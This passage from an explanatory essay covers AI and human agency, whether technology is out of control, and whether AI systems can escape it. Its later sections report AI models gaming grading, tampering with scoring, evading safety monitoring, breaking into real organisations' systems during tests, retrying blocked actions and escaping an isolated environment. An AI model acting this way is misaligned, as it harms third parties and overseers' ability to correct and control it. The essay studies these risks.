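The test covers a single reply to an imaginary user, so it can't show how the reply would affect a real one. An assistant that asked the tenant "Do you mainly want the repair, or some rent back?" would score higher, and the question might prompt some of the reflection that an instant draft cuts out. It might also annoy a tenant who had already decided. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to give real users both kinds of reply, one that asks first and one that drafts immediately, and later ask them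 whether they got what they wanted.

### Obeying a request and preserving a choice

In several of these tests, an assistant can support agency by doing what the user asked. The student wants hints, so an assistant that gives away the answer ignores the request and doesn't help the student learn. Obeying the user and supporting their agency conflict when the user asks the assistant to make a major decision. The imaginary users argue for this by saying how stressed they are. The typical assistant hesitated but then recommended something, which Sturgeon and colleagues treat as falling short.

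This seems too strict. A friend who says "I'd leave that job, and here is why, but you know things about it that I don't" still leaves the decision to the other person. A recommendation does more harm when it comes without reasons, or when the person can't judge the reasons but feels sure anyway, as many of the puzzle-solvers did.

OpenAI faces the same conflict in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Models should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people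 value.

On this approach, an instruction is evidence of what someone values, and other evidence can outweigh it. If the tenant has only asked for a letter, the assistant should write one, but if the tenant said last week that they wanted to get better at dealing with officials, the same request is harder to interpret. The word "ordinarily" leaves such cases to the model's judgement, and OpenAI says more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Only tests of the models could show whether they meet the document's standard.

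Asking assistants to protect people's agency also carries a risk. An assistant that refused to write the letter so that the tenant could practise would be deciding which skills the tenant ought to have. Most people would rather have a warm flat than practise writing letters, and choosing which tasks to hand over is itself an exercise of agency.

Designers can often avoid the conflict by having the user write first. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI drafts altered readers' impressions by about 10 points on average when the model had only a rating or a few notes to work from, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph by the writer. An assistant could therefore invite the tenant to write a rough version first, then improve it. Tenants who didn't want to could still ask for a finished letter.

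Users may not welcome such changes. Röttger and colleagues also trained a system to choose drafts that kept closer to the writer's own political position. The system reduced the distortion that writers had objected to, but writers were less willing to accept its drafts. A company that judges its assistant by how often people accept its drafts would have dropped the change.

A setting that users choose in advance could help with this. The tenant might tell the assistant to ask what they want before drafting anything important, but not before drafting routine emails. When the heating fails and the tenant demands a letter at once, the assistant could ask that one question and then write the letter. It would be following an instruction the tenant gave when they had time to think, and the tenant could still tell it to skip the question.

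## Whether technology as a whole can be out of human control

The idea of autonomous technology is that even if every car, power station and computer worked exactly as its operators intend, there might be nobody who decides where technology as a whole is going or can change its direction. This is a wider loss of control than that of a driver whose brakes fail, which involves only one car.

The claim that technology is out of human control is hard to assess because "technology" has come to cover so much. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, points out that Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as "industrial science", and in 1961 as everything a people uses to supply itself with material goods. Under the wider definition the claim is easy to show, since nobody controls everything a society makes. It is more interesting if it means people lack a kind of control they could reasonably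 expect to have, such as the ability to stop a development that most of them don't want.

The claim that technology as a whole is out of human control has three versions. The boldest is that technology has purposes of its own. Another is that it follows its own laws, so that each invention leads to the next regardless of what people want. The most modest is that people choose every step, but no person or institution controls where the steps lead.

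A traffic jam shows that the modest version can be true without the other two. The jam has no purpose, and no law of engineering requires it. It forms because a few thousand drivers each decided to leave at eight o'clock.

Hardly any philosophers defend the claim that technology as a whole has purposes of its own, though the idea has been popular in fiction since *Frankenstein*. An AI agent may pursue a goal, but that isn't a goal of technology as a whole, which also includes roads, drugs and power stations.

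### Ellul on technique

Jacques Ellul argued that technology follows its own laws. He wrote about "technique", which includes machines and any method people have devised to get a result as efficiently as possible, such as a filing system or an advertising campaign. According to *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter on Ellul's work, a technician in any organisation analyses the problem, compares the available means by their cost and chance of success, and recommends the most efficient one.

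This procedure can displace other values without anyone attacking them. Suppose hospital nurses sit with dying patients because they think it is the decent thing to do. Once managers compare every task by its cost and result, somebody has to show that this improves something measurable. If nobody can, the practice looks like a waste of time. Ellul thought this was happening throughout modern society, including in politics, education and religion.

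Ellul also argued that technique grows by its own necessities. His example in *The Technological Society* is the waste-disposal unit in kitchen sinks, which makes housework easier but washes waste into rivers. Bacteria need a lot of oxygen to break the waste down, so engineers then have to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers. Ellul concluded that technical problems require technical solutions, which create further problems, and that people play a smaller and smaller part in the process.

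The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a town could ban the units. Ellul might call the ban a technique too, since his definition includes methods of administration. But if every possible solution is a technique, we learn very little from the claim that only technique can solve the problem.

Some of the things he calls necessary are only expensive to do without. He says that France could not possibly do without a port for modern oil tankers of more than 30,000 tons. He also says that without one, small boats had to unload the tankers, which added about three dollars to each ton of crude oil. France had a good reason to build the port, but it could have kept paying the extra three dollars a ton instead.

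Efficiency alone can't determine the direction of technology, because it is always relative to a goal. The most efficient route for saving fuel may be a poor one for someone in a hurry. *In and Out of Control* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that Ellul's theory requires that people can repeat a technique in different settings, which conflicts with his belief that technique has a single essence. The paper accepts that technique may augment itself uncontrollably, but finds no reason to think that it prescribes a particular set of values.

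In his own history of technique, Ellul identifies some of the people who supplied its goals. According to *The Sociology of Technique*, he thought that churches and guilds had once held technique back, and that it spread in the nineteenth century partly because they had weakened. Capitalists favoured it because it created wealth, and governments because it increased their power. On this account, technique was hard to resist because powerful groups wanted it.

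Ellul also wrote that consumers accept whatever technique can produce. Apple's Newton, an early handheld computer, and the Betamax video recorder both failed, which is evidence against this. Hanks and Hanks (2015), who are sympathetic to Ellul, suggest in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* that he meant only that people in a technological society pursue and justify new technology in the name of efficiency, even when it turns out to be inefficient. This is much easier to believe, but people can argue about and change how they justify technology.

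### Heidegger on the world as a resource

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts that machines are means to human ends, but he thinks this description misses what is distinctive about modern technology. He argues that modern technology is a way of seeing everything as a resource on call, or "standing-reserve". An old wooden bridge across the Rhine left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant's engineers see the river as a supply of water pressure. People can become part of the standing-reserve too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests.

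Heidegger calls the demand to see things this way "Enframing", and says it is "no merely human doing". Nobody decided that people should see rivers as sources of power, even though engineers can decide whether to dam a particular river. He denies that this outlook is an unalterable fate, because people who become aware of it can relate to it more freely. He thinks the main danger is that people will forget there is any other way of seeing.

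Heidegger's claim that nobody steers is about an outlook, not the course of invention. Few would say that the love of mountains is out of control, though nobody decided that people should find mountains beautiful. Heidegger needs the further claim that Enframing drives out other ways of seeing, which he makes hard to test. He considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and replies that it is one only as an object for tour groups, which the vacation industry sends to inspect it. If enjoying the view also counts as using a resource, it is difficult to say what evidence could count against him. People who grew up with modern technology and campaign to protect a river for its own sake seem to be a counterexample.

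### Winner on drift, dependence and reverse adaptation

Winner wrote about the political side of the problem. The encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, which shares its title with Winner's book, summarises his argument that technology drifts without a fixed direction because people introduce many things for their own reasons and nobody intends the combined results. Hanks and Hanks add that the engineers, managers and politicians involved each understand only a fragment of the whole.

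A society also comes to depend on what it has built. A country with nuclear power stations needs somewhere to store the waste, even if it closes every station. Where people live in scattered houses far from shops and offices, it makes sense to buy a car but not to build an underground railway.

Winner's most original idea is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Hanks and Hanks suggest that "educated" once implied wisdom and now means having measurable, marketable skills. They also mention the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited how much nuclear power companies in the United States would have to pay after an accident. Full insurance would have been too expensive, so Congress changed the liability rules to suit the technology.

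Baird (2000), in *Organic Necessity*, describes a case that fits the idea well, though he uses it to discuss objectivity. Henry Chauncey was the first president of the Educational Testing Service, which promoted the SAT, an American college admission test. In the late 1940s he worked with the psychologist Henry Murray on a test that would give a fuller picture of someone's personality. Chauncey gave up the project in 1950 because people had to grade Murray's tests, which made them laborious and subjective. A machine could grade a test that measured a few factors that would help predict success, and Chauncey wrote that he cared more about measuring such factors than about understanding each individual completely.

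The aim became narrower to suit the method, but Chauncey knew this and gave his reasons. Congress likewise voted for the Price-Anderson Act, and has renewed it several times. Reverse adaptation can therefore remain under human control. People lose that control when they forget the wider aim, or can no longer return to it because colleges, schools and employers have all organised themselves around the score.

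Winner agrees with Ellul that nobody has a firm grasp of how societies adopt technologies and with what results, but he criticises Ellul for leaving out human agency. Winner thinks that technology is only "semiautonomous" and that people let it get out of control by overlooking that technical decisions are political. He proposes designing technologies that are more flexible and open to public participation. Ellul saw little hope of this and recommended an "ethics of non-power", in which people admit that they aren't free and decide not to do everything that technology allows.

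Ellul's remedy of refusing to use a technology fits poorly with his theory, because people who can refuse a technology do play a part in its development. The remedy is also weak in practice, since one person giving up their car won't bring back the shops that have moved to the motorway. Winner is right to look for remedies that many people can adopt together.

### Pitt's objection

Joseph Pitt, who defended the neutrality thesis, also rejects the idea of autonomous technology. Pitt (1987), in *The autonomy of technology*, argues against Ellul that the phrase "autonomous technology" commits people to a fundamentally wrong approach to the subject. Wicklein, Hames and Rufo (2001), in *Are We Thinking About Technology?*, review a later book in which he returned to the question. Pitt grants that inventions outgrow their inventors' plans, but he calls this kind of autonomy trivial because other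 people use and alter them. He says that those who fear technology "really fear men", and suggests that mystical talk about it helps people escape responsibility.

For example, someone who says technology has killed the high street leaves out the retailers who moved online, the shoppers who followed them, and the council that did nothing about the rents. Pitt's point refutes the view that technology has its own purposes.

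Wicklein and colleagues fairly object that Pitt defines autonomy as freedom from influence, which nobody has, so by that definition people wouldn't be autonomous either. Their own examples are less convincing. They say that the car itself caused roads and suburbs, but highway departments and builders made those. They call the Three Gorges Dam autonomous because it is irreversible, but breaking a vase is also irreversible, and that doesn't make the vase autonomous. Their claim that some harms appear too late for anyone to prevent is more convincing, and it is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

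### Bicycles and clean air

Social constructivists, who study how social groups influence the design of artefacts, object that technology could have developed differently. In the nineteenth century, a bicycle with a large front wheel competed with the design that people ride today. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that the modern design won because people came to see the bicycle as transport rather than mainly as sport, not because of any internal drive towards efficiency. According to *Critical Constructivism*, such findings matter politically because, if alternative designs exist, nobody can argue that the "imperatives" of technology rule out democratic control.

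The encyclopedia entry answers that Ellul was writing about the whole system of technologies, so the history of one machine, such as the bicycle, is irrelevant. This goes too far, because a system consists of particular technologies, and if enough of them could have been different, so could the system. But the bicycle's history is evidence only against the claim that technology follows fixed laws. It doesn't show that people control technology, because riders, racers and manufacturers influenced the outcome without any of them controlling it.

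Environmental law is better evidence of control. Hanks and Hanks discuss the American movement that followed Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) and led to the Environmental Protection Agency and to laws on clean air and water. They reply on Ellul's behalf that such successes are part of a larger tendency towards more technology. Power stations, for instance, dealt with acid rain by fitting scrubbers to their smokestacks.

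But the campaigners wanted less acid rain, not less technology. When a law makes companies buy scrubbers they would never have bought to save money, people have redirected technology for their own reasons. People did the same with the treaty that replaced the gas in refrigerators to protect the ozone layer. These cases refute the claim that technology develops the same way whatever people want, though they don't show that people can always change it. Power stations, for instance, are large and stay in one place, so a government can inspect them.

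Hanks and Hanks also say that people can rarely, if ever, withdraw a technology once they have introduced it. Their example of a withdrawal is the doubtful story that Japan's rulers suppressed firearms. They say Japan took up the gun again in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seemed to be a threat. If the story is true, the rulers could do without guns only while they had no armed rivals. The Dutch government's decision to end the 13-week scan is an exception, though the scan was still part of a study.

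### Lock-in

Baird accepts Pitt's view that people make every decision about technology, but argues that earlier decisions can leave them with little choice. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, on which he learned to type in 1970. By his account, its designers wanted to slow typists down because early typewriters couldn't keep up. The layout stayed after the machines improved, because manufacturers made QWERTY machines for typists who knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. Baird calls this historical momentum, and it is one source of the lock-in that van de Poel wants societies to delay.

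He adds that people don't choose the values they inherit or the moment in history when they live. This is true, but it applies to every human decision. Someone who makes dinner from what is in the fridge still chooses what to cook. The keyboard is a better example, because everyone might keep using a layout that each person would gladly replace if the others did. How much they lose depends on how much faster another layout would be, which Baird doesn't say.

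A locked-in society can sometimes free itself with a single joint decision. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No driver could have done this safely alone, but once everyone had switched, nobody had a reason to go back.

### A race that neither side wants

Competition is harder to escape than lock-in, because each side can gain by breaking a joint decision. Suppose two companies have developed rival products for a market worth $100 million. Each can release its product now or spend a year testing it first. If they release at the same time, they share the market equally. If only one releases now, it gets $80 million and the other gets $20 million. Releasing without testing costs a company $20 million in accidents and compensation. The table shows what each company earns, in millions of dollars.

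| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 60 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 60, B earns 20 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If B tests, A earns 60 by releasing now and 50 by testing. If B releases now, A earns 30 by releasing now and 20 by testing. A therefore earns more by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both release now and earn 30 each, although both would have preferred to test and earn 50 each.

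Pitt could correctly say that only people act in this example. But neither company can get the result it prefers by making a better decision, so people can choose every step and still have no control over the outcome.

In the same example, a fine could restore control. Releasing now always earns a company $10 million more than testing, so a fine of more than $10 million would make both companies test. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than $20 million. If B were in a country where the fine didn't apply, A would test and earn $20 million while B would release and earn $60 million, which would give A a strong reason to campaign against the fine.

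The companies might also restrain themselves if they expected to compete again every year. A company that broke the agreement would gain $10 million once, then lose $20 million in every later year if its rival stopped testing too. This threat doesn't deter either company when the first release settles the market for good.

Control over a race therefore depends largely on whether some authority has power over all the competitors and can check what they do. A national government can do this for power stations in its own country, but oversight is much harder for weapons or software that rival countries are developing in secret.

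### When people believe that nobody can stop it

Believing that technology is unstoppable can help make it so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In the same way, voters who think nobody can stop a technology won't campaign for a law against it. Politicians then see no demand for the law, and the technology arrives as predicted.

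Optimism alone wouldn't help the two companies, because each company would earn more by releasing now even if it were certain that the other would test. Belief matters more to whether anybody tries to introduce the fine, which is a good reason to distrust executives who call their own products inevitable. They could still be right, just as some of the banks that people expect to fail really are insolvent.

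### Lee on coevolution

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee, an engineer who has spent 40 years writing software, says he thinks people never had the control they fear losing. He rejects "digital creationism", his name for the assumption that every feature of a technology results from a deliberate decision. He thinks technologies evolve much as species do. In his view, engineers supply the mutations, but their decisions affect the result less than the programming languages and software libraries they use do.

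Society then selects among the results. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boat builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back. Bad boats sink before anyone can copy them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. But technology also changes the people who select it. In Lee's example, "Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook." This resembles the co-evolutionary perspective that van de Poel prefers, though Lee allows people less influence.

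Lee thinks privacy laws have achieved little because they are meant to change companies and engineers, while users go on giving their privacy away. He would also use laws to educate the public and influence how people use technology. He warns that breaking up monopolies could make things worse by speeding up the mutations. He thinks people can only nudge the process, but he compares it to a supertanker, which gentle nudges can turn.

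The comparison with evolution explains well why nobody planned the result, but it is a weaker argument that nobody has control. Genes mutate without foresight, whereas boatbuilders try to make boats that float. People also decide some of the conditions of selection. Nobody can choose which boats the sea sinks, but a government can ban or tax a product. A supertanker has a crew who know where they want to go, and they control the ship if it turns reliably, even if it turns slowly.

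Lee seems to think control requires foreseeing every consequence, which people can't do with their gardens or their children either. His evidence about privacy also has another possible explanation. A law that lets a company collect whatever it likes once the user clicks on a banner may fail because it requires too little of the company.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society through ordinary economic and political pressures. For this to happen, AI systems would only have to keep getting better and cheaper at the work people do. They wouldn't have to conspire against anyone or suddenly become much more capable.

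Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Even the cruellest governments in history have needed people to work for them, which put some limit on what they could do.

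If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income. They would have less to spend, and their strikes would no longer worry employers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might remain prosperous for a long time while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

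People might allow this to happen for the same reason the two companies skip their tests. A firm that insists on human oversight may be slower than its rivals and lose business to them, even if every firm's managers would rather keep people in charge. Expectations would add to the pressure. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and publishers will then need AI. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

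Jedlička objects that the scenario is technologically deterministic. All the feedback in it makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. But people who lose their jobs may organise, governments may respond, and countries may adopt AI at different speeds, so events could take different courses or reverse. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

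This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and work together to stop it. They answer that people would have to resist through politics and culture, which the companies would also be influencing. The image of the door also suits a single person better than a race, in which everyone may go through because they expect the others to.

But Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail without showing that it would. Its success depends heavily on when it starts. Workers can strike effectively only while employers still need them, so opposition would be most powerful early on, before most people had lost much. Jedlička's mechanisms make early opposition more likely, since people react to what they expect before it happens.

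But opposition wouldn't necessarily give anyone control. Riots, strikes and bans in a few countries could make the future of AI less predictable without letting people choose it. Jedlička expects that the approach of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, and an upheaval can leave a society with less control.

The argument about taxes is also uncertain, because Norway's government receives a great deal of money from oil and still answers to its voters. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. Its example suggests that citizens are more likely to keep their influence if they settle how to share the income before most of it arrives.

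## Whether AI systems can escape human control

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence even though no machine disobeys anyone. A more direct fear is that a particular AI system will act against its makers' wishes and they won't be able to stop it.

### Wiener's argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In 1949, he warned that machines able to learn from experience might come to defy people, and that "the genii in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle" (Heystee, 2023, *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*).

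In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained how a machine could get the better of its maker. Adam Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, sets out the three conditions that the argument needs:

1. All the legal moves are knowable.
2. A clear criterion scores some moves as better than others.
3. The machine can adjust its moves to score higher.

A machine can learn to outplay the person who designed it. Wiener's example was a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel at IBM, which learned to beat Samuel. The program had no mind or malice. It kept the adjustments that raised its score, and after enough games these made it a better player than Samuel. It is a counterexample to the assumption people sometimes make that they must be able to control whatever they have made.

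But Samuel lost only the games, and he could still switch off the computer. A maker loses control of the machine as well only if the score differs from what the maker wants and the machine's moves affect the maker's ability to correct it. Wiener illustrated the danger with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. When he splits it with a hatchet, both halves keep fetching water and flood the house.

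Elkus mentions computer programs that "learned to walk" by exploiting errors in a simulator's physics, and robots that were rewarded for finishing a job and disabled the sensors that would have detected more work. The robots' behavior is more worrying, because their makers would also have needed those sensors to notice that something was wrong.

Wiener's argument doesn't prove that a machine will outplay people in the world at large, because outside a game nobody can list all the possible moves. But this also means that the machine's makers can't forbid all the bad moves in advance.

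Wiener's argument applies even if, as some people object, a tool has no will and so can't want to escape. A system can have agency in the sense of pursuing a goal without having feelings or being responsible for anything. The objection does apply to films in which machines rebel out of pride or hatred. If a system does escape its makers' control, it will probably do so while carrying out some task, and the best clue to how it will fail is what its training rewarded.

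### Three ways to lose control

Elkus distinguishes three problems that people describe as technology being out of control. In one of them, Wiener's problem, designers lose control of what they made.

In one of these, people control the technology, but the wrong people benefit. Elkus retells a story about Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop and no money for security software. Intruders record her through the laptop's camera and microphone. The experts who developed computer security didn't set out to harm people like her, but they had armies and large organisations in mind, and they produced tools that she could neither afford nor understand. Better engineering for those clients wouldn't help her. She would need a say in what engineers build, or someone to speak for her.

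Another way to lose control, which Elkus takes from Winner, is for people to become so dependent on a technology that they serve its needs. Users work around a program's faults for so long that they forget these are faults. Armies buy networks to give junior officers more freedom, but generals then use the video links to command corporals. When fighting becomes too fast for people to follow, analysts recommend handing more of it to machines. Elkus remarks that people do all this of their own accord, though an outsider might suspect a hostile computer of arranging it.

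The three problems need different remedies, and solving one can make another worse. For example, an AI system that always followed its instructions would be more useful to a government that wanted to spy on its citizens. People can also depend on an obedient system so much that they can't stop using it. If a hospital has dismissed everyone who knew how to plan shifts, it can't switch off its scheduling software, even if the software would shut down on command.

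Elkus accepts that Wiener's warning can't be discounted, but is scornful of many who have taken it up. They imagine an adversary that foresees every human move and can get out of any container, and then propose research to make it safe. No research would help against such an adversary. This is a fair criticism of the most extreme scenarios, but to cause a disaster, an AI system would only have to be better than the particular people and safeguards it was up against.

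### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Models that learn to game a grade might eventually take over, and as in Wiener's argument, they wouldn't have to hate anybody to do so. A model that raises its score by a trick gets the same reward as one that does the work, so training encourages both. As models improve, they find more tricks, and graders find it harder to tell good work from work that only looks good. When a company penalises the tricks it notices, training still rewards the ones it misses. Meanwhile, the company gives models more of its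 work, including checking other models. Eventually the surest way to get a high score may be to control whatever produces the score and prevent anyone from changing it.

There is some evidence that AI systems can take the early steps toward escaping human control. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computers, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get around safety monitoring. Cheating on ordinary tasks can therefore develop into much more serious misbehavior, although none of the publicly available models Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

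The experiment also suggests that finding and repairing the faulty tasks could help, but this may be difficult to keep up. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 per cent of the training tasks it was using, and it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them.

The last step in the argument is the weakest. A model that cheats to finish one task doesn't obviously have a reason to cooperate with thousands of other copies or to hold on to power afterwards. The three-year figure doesn't follow from the argument either, since it depends on how fast models improve and how much work companies hand over to them. The argument does explain why better models could be harder to control even if nobody intended them to be.

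### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 partly test both the fear that AI systems can escape human control and the doubts about it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September the company added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and it has engaged METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently.

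In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The safeguards that come with released models were off, as is usual in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

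| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used a password leaked by a computer that installed it to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
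| **An internal research model** | Broke into outside systems | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped when it noticed the mistake |
| **An early Claude Opus 4.6** | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this in depth |

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to tests that gave the models false information, which the models treated as true, rather than to "a model deciding to break out". Anthropic had similarly described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures.

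By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the network was real. The model acknowledged that it might do real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless about the consequences.

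The September incidents therefore had two causes. The partner left the connection open, and none of the incidents would have happened if it had been closed. The models also carried on despite strong signs that they had reached a real company, when a person would be expected to stop and ask. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide what the models had done, which matters to Christiano's argument.

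Two other cases are harder to blame on internet access left open by mistake. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had turned on internet access deliberately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and real people and organisations were affected. In the second, which OpenAI disclosed in July, several of its models used an unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment.

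Models also misbehaved outside tests of hacking. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms and reached data they should have had to pay for. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

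### What "out of control" adds

If an owner leaves a gate open and their horse wanders out, the owner has set things up badly. If the horse then tramples the neighbour's garden, it has also behaved badly. But few people would say the horse was out of control unless the owner tried to bring it back and couldn't.

By this standard, the models in the September report were still under human control. The testers could have ended any of the runs, and no model tried to prevent them. They didn't end the runs because nobody knew what was happening. That failure is less frightening than a loss of control, and continuous monitoring can largely fix it.

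The ability to stop a system is much less useful if the damage comes first. Mythos 5's malicious package was available for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it. "Out of control" should therefore also cover a system that acts too fast for anyone to correct it, even if it would stop when told to.

Persistence is worrying for the same reason. When researchers added a safeguard that blocked Mythos 5's actions, the model often tried a slightly different version. The changes were simple, and the safeguard caught many of them. But a model that treats a restriction as an obstacle might treat an instruction to stop the same way, and more capable models would find better ways around it. The OpenAI case is the closest to a literal escape, because the way out was blocked.

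Newer models show signs of improvement. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, also newer. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so it is difficult to say how they would behave in a real network.

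### Is it the wrong thing to fear?

Some critics think that talk of AI escaping distracts people from the companies in charge of it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises US senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI, in a 2025 video, as a force that acts on society from outside. People who see AI this way may settle for "guardrails" and stop asking who designs it and for whose benefit.

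The incidents suggest that the two concerns are connected. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included tasks that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The company released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Anyone who fears a takeover has good reason to ask how companies make such choices. Sanders also addresses employers, going on to propose higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour working week.

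The essay's better point is that warnings can start races. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and asking him to support faster experiments. The letter helped to start the American bomb project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. A warning that asks every company to slow down differs from one that asks for faster work. But Anthropic calls for a verifiable slowdown across the industry while it goes on building more powerful models, and a rival may take more notice of the models than of the warning.

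Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) offer a more reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that powerful technologies take decades to spread through an economy, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. They also distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it, which people can limit through restricted access, monitoring and fail-safes even if the model doesn't behave perfectly. In a later guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" didn't mean the effects would be mundane or predictable.

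The 2026 incidents partly support these arguments. Ordinary precautions would have prevented the September break-ins, and the software library removed the malicious package quickly. But slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that does harm before its release, when it has no customers. Institutions also can't respond to a problem until they know about it. One of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

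Heystee objects from the opposite direction, drawing on Ellul to argue that technology is already out of control because society pursues efficiency instead of ends people have chosen. He thinks those who warn about AI make three mistakes: they look for one identifiable machine that might go wrong, they assume people can still redirect its development, and they place the danger in the future. He avoids the word "rogue" because most people cooperate willingly with the system. He doesn't dismiss the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence, but he thinks worrying about it can persuade people they are in control now.

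Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 is the kind of case Heystee has in mind. Nobody there wanted a reckless model, but usability counted in the decision, and the company chose the less cautious version. Yet it later reversed its priorities, which would be hard to explain if people could no longer redirect anything. The two problems are also worth keeping apart for practical purposes, because somebody can end the run if a model is breaking into a company's database, but nobody can stop a society's preference for efficiency that way.

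The remaining complaint, from van de Poel in 2020, is that fear of a takeover does little to help anyone design a better system. That was reasonable at the time, but the warnings have since become more specific because there are now systems to examine. After the break-ins, Anthropic advised its partners to check that a test can be solved by permitted means, since models look for other ways when it can't. It also told them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions that might turn out to be false.

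### Meaningful human control

An off switch is a modest kind of control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a stricter standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Much of the debate they were contributing to concerned weapons. A soldier who has a few seconds to approve each target a computer selects is involved in every decision, but may have very little influence over who gets killed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set two conditions that don't depend on how often a person presses a button:

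- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

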